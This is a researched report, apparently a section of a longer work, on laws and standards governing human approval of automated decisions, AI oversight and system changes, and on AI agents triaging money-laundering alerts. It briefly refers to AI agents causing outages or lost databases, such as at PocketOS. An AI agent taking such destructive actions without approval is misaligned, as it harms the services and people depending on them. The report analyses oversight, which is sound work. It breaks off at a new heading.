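The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, several of which concern approval of the method. It recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, include any legal advice on that question, and state whether the government's solicitor has reviewed and agreed with that advice. It also recommended that the benefits agency tell senior officials about tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the government has since carried out the recommendations on the budget process and on how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

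The rules for automated decisions have taken longer. The Royal Commission proposed a consistent legal framework under which agencies would explain their systems in plain language, offer a clear path to review, and let independent experts examine the rules. It also proposed a body with the power to audit the systems. According to ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*, digital rights advocates have gone further and asked for rights closer to those in European data protection law.

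The government accepted the framework and the audit body in 2023 (UTS, 2023). The Attorney-General's Department's consultation paper *Use of automated decision making by government* counts 46 instances of existing legislation that authorise automated decisions, some with detailed safeguards and others with none. The Attorney-General is now responsible for developing the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*.

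On 7 September 2026, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill because, she said, the framework "still doesn't exist". OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) summarises the bill as requiring risk assessments and explanations, banning unlawful automation, and generally preventing agencies from automating discretionary decisions. The restriction on automating discretionary decisions might not have stopped Robodebt, since dividing a total by 26 takes no discretion. The ban on unlawful automation would have covered it, but only once someone with the power to enforce the ban had established that averaging was unlawful.

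## What the law requires a person to approve

When Australia ran Robodebt, it had no general law on automated decisions. The European Union has had one since 2018, and the United Kingdom rewrote its version in 2025. How each law applies depends on how much a person actually contributes to a decision. Other rules cover changes to computer systems, mainly in finance, card payments and drug manufacturing.

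Few of these rules require a person to approve every action beforehand. The rules on decisions and AI systems mostly require that a person can step in. Rules on system changes require approval, but rarely require the approver to be human.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about individuals that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect (Verfassungsblog, 2023). Refusing a loan or reclaiming a benefit would normally qualify. Article 22 describes a "right" not to be subject to such decisions, but Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) explains that the EU's top court treats it as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it.

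There are three exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a human has to intervene only after the decision, and only if the person asks. The person can also give their side and contest the result. If no exception applies, a human has to make the decision before it takes effect.

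Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, but an organisation can't escape it by employing someone to click "confirm". In guidelines they finalised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities said that fabricated human involvement doesn't count, and that whoever oversees the decision needs the authority and competence to change it.

### The SCHUFA ruling

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first ruled on the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to pay their debts. A lender had refused a loan to a woman the court calls OQ, who then asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. SCHUFA gave her her score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret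 and argued that its customers made the decisions.

The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract, in the wording Michalsons reproduces. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the German court had described a low score as leading to a refusal "in almost all cases". The CJEU was also concerned that there would be a gap in protection if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, because SCHUFA would not be bound by Article 22 and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

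The SCHUFA ruling therefore applies even if someone at the bank makes the final decision. Suppose 1,000 people with low scores apply for loans and the bank's staff refuse 980 of them. That rate, like the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's prompts, doesn't show whether the staff were careless or the scores were good. The difference may not matter under the ruling, because the score in effect decides the outcome either way. The court didn't say what percentage counts as "strong" reliance, and it sent the case back to the German court to determine whether a national exemption allowed this kind of scoring.

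A company that sells risk scores for compliance checks could, like SCHUFA, be making automated decisions itself if its customers nearly always act on the scores. The ruling is less clear about scores an organisation calculates for its own use, but if its staff merely confirm them, the organisation is probably making solely automated decisions. To show otherwise, it would need records of what other evidence staff considered and when they departed from the score.

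### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles took effect on 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The equivalent provision for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same test.

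The Act doesn't fully define "meaningful". It requires organisations to consider how far the decision depends on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of personal characteristics such as reliability. It also lets ministers settle particular cases by regulation. Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that an employer needs someone who can influence the decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it.

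The bank's 980 refusals might be treated differently in the two systems. In the UK, the main issue would be what the staff did. If they read payslips, spoke to applicants and were free to approve the loan, their involvement was probably meaningful, however often they agreed with the score. If they spent five seconds on each file, it probably wasn't. This test comes closer to measuring the quality of a review, but it requires evidence that many organisations may not keep. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, reports in its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

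Failing the test also has milder consequences in the UK. The ICO describes the new approach as "a right of challenge with safeguards" rather than a prohibition, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*. An organisation may fully automate most significant decisions if it informs people, lets them comment and contest the result, and provides human intervention when they ask for it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A lender that removes its loan officers therefore takes on extra duties in the UK but needs one of the three exceptions in the EU.

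The ICO opened a consultation on its detailed guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March 2026. The new definition already applies, whether or not the guidance is final.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves as well as how organisations use them. Article 14 applies to those the Act classifies as high-risk. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, has to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the overseers must be able to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

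- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar.

Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system has to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

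The last two abilities depend on having time to react, which nobody had at PocketOS. Stopping in a "safe state" also matters, because an agent that stops partway through a repair may leave a service worse than before. Google's Red Button, which pauses every agent action at once, has this problem.

The provider only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, and awareness doesn't prevent it. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment had been warned not to rely on the automated checks, and still missed most of the hidden defects. A provider might try to comply by adding a paragraph about automation bias to the manual. The requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively" could support a stricter reading, in which the provider has to test whether reviewers catch errors, but no court has yet ruled on this.

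Article 14 requires human approval before anyone acts on an AI system's output in only one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that the requirement is disproportionate. Those authorities are likely to be among the main users of such systems, so the exemption could cover most uses.

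### Which compliance systems are high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its purpose appears in a list called Annex III. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, names the areas on the list, which include employment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure, and essential services and benefits.

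In that last area, Annex III covers AI that public authorities use to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits, and AI that assesses people's creditworthiness. It exempts AI for detecting financial fraud, though bank supervisors have their own guidance on financial crime. An agent that answers security questionnaires, like Cyber Sierra's, doesn't fit any of the areas. A tool that monitors employees for breaches of company rules might fall under the employment category, which includes systems that evaluate workers' behaviour.

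The EU AI Act would probably not have covered Robodebt. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that not every automated decision system meets the Act's definition of AI, which requires the system to infer how to produce its output. Robodebt divided yearly income by 26 under a fixed rule, which involves no such inference. Article 22 of the GDPR covers any automated processing, so it would protect better against a scheme like Robodebt.

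Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category. Under the draft guidelines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human involvement can't change a system's purpose, so it doesn't affect the classification. Splitting the work between agents doesn't avoid the high-risk category either. Judging by another law firm Arthur Cox's account of the guidelines, if one agent collects a claimant's records and another recommends whether to stop the benefit, they count as a single system.

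General-purpose agents are harder to classify. The European Commission would treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding a use in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes it. If the provider does exclude high-risk uses and a customer adopts the system for one anyway, the customer may take on the provider's duties. For example, a city council that configured an ordinary office agent to assess benefit claims could become responsible for designing the oversight that Article 14 requires.

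### Which DevOps systems are high-risk

DevOps agents could fall under the Act's critical infrastructure category, which includes critical digital infrastructure. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* quotes the Act's explanation, which refers to a list in another EU law. That list includes cloud services, data centres and the domain name system, which translates web addresses into numeric addresses.

But the category is narrow. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) identifies three conditions in the draft guidelines:

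1. The AI has to be a "safety component", which directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
2. Its purpose has to concern the management and operation of that infrastructure.
3. The authorities have to have designated the organisation that uses it as a critical entity.

The European Commission's draft *Critical Infrastructure* gives an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre as an example of a high-risk system. The high-risk category excludes systems that manage trouble tickets, optimise a network or predict its load, as well as systems used only for cybersecurity.

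Most of the agents in earlier sections would therefore fall outside Article 14, so it offers little protection against large outages or lost databases. For example, an AI agent that did the same job as the automated task behind Cloudflare's February 2026 outage would probably not be high-risk, because its purpose would be to manage internet addresses rather than prevent physical harm.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, confirms that AI used solely for efficiency, automation or convenience, in ways unrelated to safety, is not a safety component, but that AI does qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety. An agent that can reconfigure a network carrying emergency calls is a borderline case. Its purpose may be efficiency, but a wrong change could prevent someone from calling an ambulance. The European Commission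 gives a similar reason for treating a traffic-control system as high-risk, since gridlock could obstruct emergency services.

A system's power to act also seems to affect whether it is high-risk. In the draft examples, a system that warns electricity grid operators about a likely outage is not high-risk, partly because it leaves the response to them. An agent that switched the loads itself would be harder to exclude from the high-risk category. This is in slight tension with the principle that human involvement has no effect on classification. The guidance is likely distinguishing tools designed only to advise from tools designed to act while a person monitors them.

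The draft guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission published them in May, before the Omnibus became law. A final version was expected by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026).

### The delay until December 2027

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the EU published the Omnibus on 24 July and it came into force on 27 July. It moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet.

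The Omnibus attributes the delay partly to a lack of technical standards that would give companies a recognised way to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

McCann FitzGerald explains that Annex III systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption suits a machine that stays the same for ten years better than an agent whose supplier replaces the underlying model every few months. An organisation could lose the exemption and have to provide human oversight if a new model counts as a significant design change.

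### System changes at EU financial firms

The rules on system changes are more direct about approval. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA, unrelated to the DORA surveys of software teams) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 9 requires firms to record, test, assess, approve, implement and verify all changes to their computer systems in a controlled way.

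Article 17 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 makes separation of duties a legal requirement. Firms need mechanisms to keep the functions that approve changes independent of those that request and implement them. The rule covers changes to software, hardware and security parameters, so a bank would need independent approval to change a role's permissions, the kind of setting that Amazon blamed for the Cost Explorer interruption. Firms must also plan how to abort a change or recover from one that fails.

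One can reasonably argue that Article 17 allows an AI reviewer to be the independent approver, because it refers to "functions" and doesn't mention people. EU lawmakers evidently specify when they want a human, since the AI Act requires "natural persons" to confirm biometric matches.

Independence would be difficult to prove, however. If the developers who run the coding agent can also edit the reviewing agent's instructions, they control both the change and its approval. A bank would have a better case if its risk department owned the reviewing agent, set its criteria and prevented developers from changing it. Even then, the two agents might miss the same problems. The bank's management body also remains responsible for technology risk under the Act, and a supervisor might well expect a person to approve important changes. It is safer for people to approve a category of routine changes in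 advance and let the AI reviewer confirm that each change belongs to it.

The rules for emergency changes are more flexible. Firms need safeguards for these changes, but Article 17 provides for assessing and approving them after implementation. A bank could, in principle, let an agent restart a failed payment server at 3 a.m. and have an independent approver review the repair in the morning. This suits cases where waiting would do more harm than a wrong repair, as long as the firm doesn't label ordinary changes as emergencies to avoid waiting for approval.

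### Card payments: PCI DSS

Businesses that handle card data usually agree by contract to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which is not a law but a standard published by a council the card companies founded. Requirement 6.5.1 in version 4.0.1, from 2024, covers every change to the relevant production systems. The business has to record the reason for the change and its effect on security, test the change, have a way to return to a secure state, and keep "documented change approval by authorized parties".

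The phrase "authorized parties" doesn't expressly exclude an AI reviewer. Suppose an online shop requires only one approval and turns on the GitHub option that lets Copilot's approval count. Its records would show Copilot as the approver of a change to the checkout page. An assessor would probably ask who authorised Copilot to accept that risk, and the shop would need to show more than that an administrator had turned on the option.

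The standard is more specific about code review. If a business manually reviews its own software before release, the reviewer must be an individual who knows secure coding and did not write the code, and management must approve the result. The standard also allows automated review, so an AI tool can look for vulnerabilities. But the tool can't be the "individual" in a manual review, and an automated review that finds no faults is not the same as a person's approval of the change.

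PCI DSS normally requires separate roles for production and test environments, but it lets teams with few staff use other procedures that keep people accountable, such as separate accounts for each environment. This option would suit someone like Grigorev, who had nobody to approve his changes.

### Company accounts: Sarbanes-Oxley

Section 404 of the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting each year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. The Act doesn't specify who must approve a code change, but auditors look for separation of duties because a company can't rely on its accounts if one person can secretly change the software that produces them.

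For example, a customer pays $1,200 for a year's subscription, and the company should record $100 of revenue each month. A developer changes one line of code, and the software records all $1,200 on the first day, which overstates the first month's revenue by $1,100. If that developer can also release the change alone, the company might report its results before anyone else sees the change.

Auditors commonly select a sample of changes and check each for a request, a test result and an approval from someone other than the developer. They also check who has permission to release code. If an auditor examines 25 changes and finds an approval for each, up to about 11% of all changes could still lack one (at 95% confidence). The sample also gives little evidence that the approvers read the code, because an approval clicked after six seconds leaves much the same record as one given after an hour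 of review.

An AI reviewer isn't ruled out here either, because auditors already accept automated controls, such as software that blocks a payment without a matching invoice. Such a control gives the same answer every time, so an auditor can test it a few times and then check that nobody has altered it. But an AI reviewer may give different answers on the same change, and its supplier may update the model during the year. The auditor would need to run more tests, and the company would need to control changes to the reviewer as strictly as changes to the accounting software. Many companies may find it simpler to keep a human approver for the few systems that feed their accounts.

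Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the company's financial reports and their responsibility for its controls, and an AI agent cannot sign for them. Both officers rely on approvals given at lower levels, so they have a personal reason to ask how many of those came from software.

### Medicine manufacturing: the draft Annex 22

The EU's rules on good manufacturing practice govern how medicine makers control production. On 7 July 2025, the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, which would add rules for AI, and took comments until 7 October. The requirements below come from that draft, and a final version may differ in some details.

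The draft is stricter about the technology than any of the rules above. In critical applications, which directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, it would allow only models that don't learn during use and always give the same output for the same input. This could allow a fixed model that inspects photographs of vials for cracks, but would rule out a language model that decides whether a batch is safe, even if a person approved each answer. In less critical work, such as drafting training material, manufacturers could use language models if qualified staff make sure the output is suitable.

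The draft also covers a case that the other rules largely ignore, where a manufacturer tests a model less thoroughly because an operator will check its results. The manufacturer would then have to define the operator's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, someone might have to check every output. The manufacturer could measure an inspector's performance by mixing vials with known cracks into the line, much as Anthropic swapped in dangerous commands to test people's attention.

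EU medicines law already requires a Qualified Person, a named expert with specified training, to certify each batch before the manufacturer releases it for sale. Annex 22 would not replace that person's signature.

### The rules compared

| Rule | Action covered | Must a human approve beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Article 22** | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | A person must take the decision unless the contract, law or consent exception applies |
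| **UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D** | The same kind of decision | Usually no, but people can ask for human intervention afterwards; stricter limits for sensitive data |
| **AI Act, Article 14** (from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses) | Use of high-risk AI systems | No, but someone must be able to override and stop the system |
| **AI Act, Article 14(5)** (from 2 December 2027) | Acting on a remote biometric identification | Yes, two people, with possible exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum authorities |
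| **EU Digital Operational Resilience Act and Regulation 2024/1774** | Changes to financial firms' computer systems | An independent function must approve, but the text doesn't specify a human; emergency changes can get approval afterwards |
| **PCI DSS 4.0.1** | Changes to production systems that fall under the card-data rules | An authorised party must approve, not expressly a human; manual code reviews need a second person and management approval |
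| **Sarbanes-Oxley Act** | Changes to systems that feed a listed company's accounts | Not under the Act itself, but auditors usually look for approval by someone other than the developer |
| **Draft EU Annex 22** (July 2025) | AI in medicine manufacturing | Depends on the use and on how well the manufacturer has tested the model |
| **EU medicines law** | Release of each batch of medicine | Yes, a Qualified Person |

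## Money-laundering alerts and suspicious activity reports

Banks must monitor their customers' transactions for signs of money laundering (disguising criminal proceeds as legitimate income) and report suspicious activity to the authorities. Their monitoring software raises many false alerts, so much of the work is dismissing them. AI agents have begun to take over parts of this work, and few rules specify which decisions they may make alone.

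### From an alert to a report

Suppose a café's account normally receives about $8,000 a month. In one week, eleven strangers send it $46,000 in total, and $45,000 of that goes straight on to a new account abroad. An American bank would handle this in up to five steps:

1. Monitoring software detects that most of the incoming money left within days and raises an alert.
2. In triage, an analyst or an agent looks up the customer's file, earlier alerts and the senders, and either closes the alert or passes it on.
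3. An investigator examines linked accounts and may have someone ask the owner about the money. She may have sold her kitchen equipment and paid a supplier, or she may be a "money mule", who lets criminals move money through her account.
4. If the bank still suspects a crime, it files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit. It generally has 30 days from when it detects grounds for suspicion. The report includes a narrative that explains what happened and why it looks suspicious.
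5. The bank decides separately whether to restrict or close the account.

Software has long done the first step because of the volume of transactions. HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a paper from Hong Kong's bank supervisor, describes a global bank that monitors over a billion transactions a month and filed more than 137,000 reports in 2025, or roughly one for every 88,000 transactions.

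According to the HKMA, AI now also triages alerts, summarises cases and drafts narratives, but few Hong Kong banks let autonomous agents take part in detection itself. One of the HKMA's case studies describes a machine-learning model that ranks alerts by risk. A diagram in the case study carries the name of the Singaporean bank OCBC and lists, as a proof of concept, an agent that writes investigation reports.

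### Who has to make each decision

No US rule requires a person to close an alert, so where people close every one, that is mostly bank practice. Banks must have internal controls, staff training, independent testing and a designated individual who coordinates and monitors day-to-day compliance, as FinCEN (2026) sets out in a proposed reform of anti-money-laundering programmes. That individual is responsible for the whole programme but doesn't have to see every alert. The HKMA expects "supervised augmentation" rather than autonomous decisions in the near future. It describes people setting the thresholds and escalation routes, which an agent could then apply to thousands of alerts.

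Wrongly closed alerts are hard to discover because nobody appeals them. The launderer has no reason to complain, and the victims don't know that the alert existed.

Banks also have a person check drafted reports, with some encouragement from supervisors. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, lists agents that act without human validation and approval among the risks in its 2026 oversight report, and suggests that firms consider where to keep a person involved. Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success depends increasingly on recognising when not to trust machine-generated findings. For example, an agent that finds no connection in the bank's records between the café owner and the people who paid her might write that there is none, and a reviewer who reads only the draft wouldn't know that the agent had checked only those records.

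US law requires banks to file suspicious activity reports but doesn't specify that a person must approve them. The UK's stricter rules require a firm's nominated officer to consider each internal report and determine whether there are grounds for suspicion. There is good reason to have a person decide in the US too. The report names the customer to law enforcement, and the bank is not allowed to tell the customer about it, so an innocent customer has no chance to correct it.

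The EU will have the clearest rule on closing accounts. From July 2027, its new anti-money-laundering regulation will require meaningful human intervention when a bank uses AI to decide whether to refuse or end a customer relationship, in addition to the limits in data-protection law. In the US, human involvement in this decision is again largely up to the bank. In September 2026, US regulators clarified that a bank may tell a customer that a closure could relate to suspected fraud, and may ask where the money came from, provided it doesn't reveal a suspicious activity report (summarised in Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly*, 2026). The bank can therefore ask the café owner for her invoices before it closes her account.

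Another bank in the HKMA's paper scores each application for a business account as pass, reject or review, and sends only the "review" cases to a person. It can also freeze payments in near real time. A temporary freeze is easier to defend than an automatic rejection, because the money might be abroad before anyone could approve the freeze, and a person can lift the freeze the next morning. But a few days without access to an account can still leave a café unable to pay its staff.

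### The gap in US guidance

Bank supervisors' main guidance on models doesn't settle how much an agent may do. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), which covers statistical models and conventional machine learning. A footnote excludes agentic AI and generative AI, which includes the language models behind most current agents, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should still use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for these systems.

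The café's alert could pass through three kinds of software, and the guidance clearly covers only one of them. It probably doesn't cover a fixed rule that raises the alert, because it excludes rule-based software that has no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. It covers a machine-learning model that ranks the alert, but not a language-model agent that closes it, even though the agent makes the most consequential decision of the three.

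For the models it covers, the guidance recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts with enough influence to get a model changed examine it critically. Robodebt needed this kind of approval of its method more than it needed extra caseworkers. But the guidance is aimed mainly at banks with over $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

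In November, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, gave its examiners a framework that covers generative and agentic AI. OCC (2026) calls the technology "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order. It suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm or an agent can do more by itself, even if the technology is simple. For example, a rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By the same reasoning, an agent that closes alerts needs more oversight than one that summarises them.

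The OCC's framework covers prior approval and live monitoring by a person but requires neither. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) emphasises that it creates no new expectations for banks. The OCC prepared the framework with AI's help and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved it. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that their umbrella group published a similar aid in September, with questions, document lists and risk tiers.

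FinCEN's proposed rule would give banks a reason to use more AI. According to Paul Weiss' *FinCEN Proposes Program Rule to Fundamentally Reform BSA/AML Compliance*, the rule is meant to reward innovation that demonstrably works, including AI and other advanced monitoring tools. It was still a proposal in late October and would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issues a final version.

Under the proposal and the parallel ones from bank regulators, supervisors would focus on "significant or systemic" failures instead of isolated ones. This could affect AI agents and people differently. A supervisor could reasonably call it a systemic failure if an agent accepted the same kind of forged invoice 25 times, whereas 25 analysts who each overlooked one suspicious customer would have made 25 isolated mistakes.

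### What banks have reported so far

The global bank in the HKMA's paper replaced much of its rule-based monitoring with a machine-learning system called Dynamic Risk Assessment. The HKMA doesn't name the bank, but the details match HSBC, which developed a system of that name with Google Cloud. False positives fell by 60%, the bank detected two to four times as much suspicious activity, and investigations became about 50% faster.

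These are large improvements, if the figures are representative. The HKMA doesn't say how many alerts the figures are based on or how the bank looked for cases that the new system missed. Analysts still review what the system flags, so the figures measure detection, not how accurately an agent would close alerts by itself.

The bank that scores applications also used machine learning on existing customers. Of the customers the old rules had rated as medium risk, the model rated 42% as high risk. The bank escalated 70% of these for investigation, and the HKMA reports that the bank ended its relationship with 40% over financial crime concerns. The old rules may have missed many risky customers. But the main drawback of a stricter model would be that innocent customers lose their accounts, and the HKMA doesn't report how many did.

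Large banks openly accept that better monitoring may miss some activity that the old systems caught. In *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025), the Wolfsberg Group, an association of international banks, argues that old rules flagged too much activity and produced many reports of little use to the police. The group recommends measuring precision, the share of alerts that are genuinely suspicious, and recall, the share of all known suspicious cases that the system finds.

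The Wolfsberg Group also wants lighter checks on these models. It complains that overlapping reviews delay new models by months while criminals change their methods, and argues that an imperfect model is worth running if it finds crime that the bank would otherwise miss. This argument is convincing for a model that adds alerts, because its mistakes mostly waste analysts' time, but much less so for an agent that closes alerts, because each mistake hides a real case. The banks also have a financial interest in lighter validation. The group's statement supports its case with a 2021 declaration by US regulators, which SR 26-2 has since replaced.

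### Checking the alerts an agent closes

Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts in a month, of which 500 merit a report. An agent closes 7,600 of the false alerts and wrongly closes 25 that merit a report.

| | Merits a report | False alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent closes it** | 25 | 7,600 | 7,625 |
| **Agent passes it to a person** | 475 | 1,900 | 2,375 |
| **Total** | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

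The agent's recall is 95%. Analysts now see 2,375 alerts instead of 10,000, and one in five is real instead of one in twenty. At 15 minutes per alert, triage takes about 590 hours instead of 2,500.

The obvious safeguard, having people check a random sample of the closures, can miss the agent's errors. Only 0.3% of the closures are wrong, so a 5% sample, about 381 alerts, contains an average of 1.25 errors. There is a 28% chance that it contains none (0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28), and the bank might then conclude that the agent makes no mistakes when it is missing one real case in twenty.

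That calculation assumes the people checking the sample recognise every error. If they recognise only half, the chance of finding no errors rises to 53%. They might well recognise fewer if they know the agent has already cleared each alert and nearly all of its closures are right.

A larger sample would help, but the bank would need to check about 860 closures to have a 95% chance of including at least one error, and these would contain only about three of the 25 wrongly closed cases. The other 22 would stay closed unless the bank worked out what the three had in common and searched for similar cases. Repeating the 5% sample every month would also help. The chance of four samples in a row without an error is only about 0.6%, but by then the agent would have wrongly closed 100 cases.

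The bank could focus its checks on the agent's least certain closures. This would adapt below-the-line testing, which the Wolfsberg Group mentions and which means lowering the threshold for an alert to see what lies just beneath it. If 20 of the 25 errors were among the 1,000 least certain closures, a random sample of 381 of those would contain seven or eight errors on average. The bank would still need some random checks across all closures to find the other five errors, where the agent was confident.

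Testing the agent on old cases is even more efficient. If the bank gives it 500 past cases that led to well-founded reports, an agent with 95% recall will wrongly close about 25 of them, so errors make up 5% of the test instead of 0.3%. However, old cases include only the kinds of crime the bank already knew how to find. Experts would also have to select the cases, because banks filed some reports mainly to protect themselves.

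An undetected error can also affect future decisions. If the bank trains its next model on closed alerts as examples of innocent behaviour, the 25 wrong closures train it to miss similar cases.

### Manual review also misses cases

The fair comparison is with the analysts the agent replaces, who also miss some cases. According to the HKMA, OCBC's old rules produced so many false positives that they caused alert fatigue and raised the risk of missing important cases.

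Suppose that analysts who triage all 10,000 alerts miss 10% of the real cases, or 50. The agent wrongly closes only 25, but analysts still have to judge the alerts it passes on. If they still miss 10% of the remaining 475 real cases, or about 48, the total is 73, which is more than the bank would miss without the agent. The bank misses fewer cases with the agent only if the analysts' miss rate falls below about 5.3%.

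Whether it falls that far probably depends on what the bank does with the time it saves. If it keeps all its analysts, they can spend an hour on each alert instead of 15 minutes, and perhaps ring the customer, but if it cuts the team by three-quarters, each alert still gets 15 minutes. Analysts might become more attentive when one case in five is real, but Yan's participants didn't become stricter when they had fewer requests to judge.

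The argument for automation is stronger when a bank can't keep up with its alerts. If a team can review only 8,000 of the 10,000 alerts each month, the backlog grows by 2,000, including about 100 real cases if the team takes them in order. After six months, 600 real cases are waiting, and most of the money has probably been moved elsewhere. An agent that permanently misses 25 real cases a month could be much better, even though the backlog, in theory, only delays cases.

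A less risky option is for the agent to rank the alerts without closing any, as OCBC's model does, so that analysts read the most suspicious first. The team in this example would still leave 2,000 alerts unread, but those would be the least likely to matter, and an analyst could return to them if new evidence appeared. A bank could then let the agent start closing alerts, one well-tested type at a time, much as Google gradually gives its incident-repair agents more autonomy.

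### Transactions that never raise an alert

All of these checks begin with an alert. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiracy charges that included money laundering, and agreed to pay about $3 billion in penalties. According to the US Justice Department, the bank did not automatically monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. It excluded most cheques and all domestic transfers through the ACH system, which Americans use for wages and bills. Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts.

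If the café had been a TD Bank customer and the eleven strangers had paid by ACH, those payments would not have entered the monitoring system, so neither an analyst nor an AI agent would have seen them, however well they judged alerts. A sample of closed alerts could have contained no errors even though most of the bank's transactions went unexamined.

Branch staff can sometimes fill such a gap by reporting what they notice. At TD Bank, some employees recognised suspicious cash deposits, but the leader of one network gave staff more than $57,000 in gift cards, and the deposits continued for years. More reviewers at the alert stage would not have solved that problem either.

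The decision about which transactions to leave out needed approval. The Wolfsberg Group advises banks to make sure everyone involved knows which products and transaction types a monitoring system doesn't cover. It also suggests using the share of transactions a model analyses as one measure of the model's importance. A simple program could compare the payments in a bank's ledger with those that reach the monitoring system each day. If the ledger shows $100 million and the monitoring system receives $8 million, a named person should have to explain the other $92 million and sign off on the risk.

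Even if the totals matched, the rules might not work on every type of payment. The bank could test this by sending invented suspicious payments of each type through a copy of the system. If a test ACH payment raised no alert, the bank would know about the gap before a launderer found it.

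## Delve and the auditor's signature on automated compliance reports

A bank can rarely inspect the security of an outside firm that runs its payroll, so it usually asks that firm for a SOC 2 report. For this report, an independent accountant examines how the firm protects its customers' data and gives an opinion. Delve, an American startup, sells software that helps companies prepare for the examination. In March 2026, an anonymous customer alleged that Delve had written the accountants' conclusions in advance and that accountants had signed them without testing anything. Delve denies this.

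### What the auditor signs

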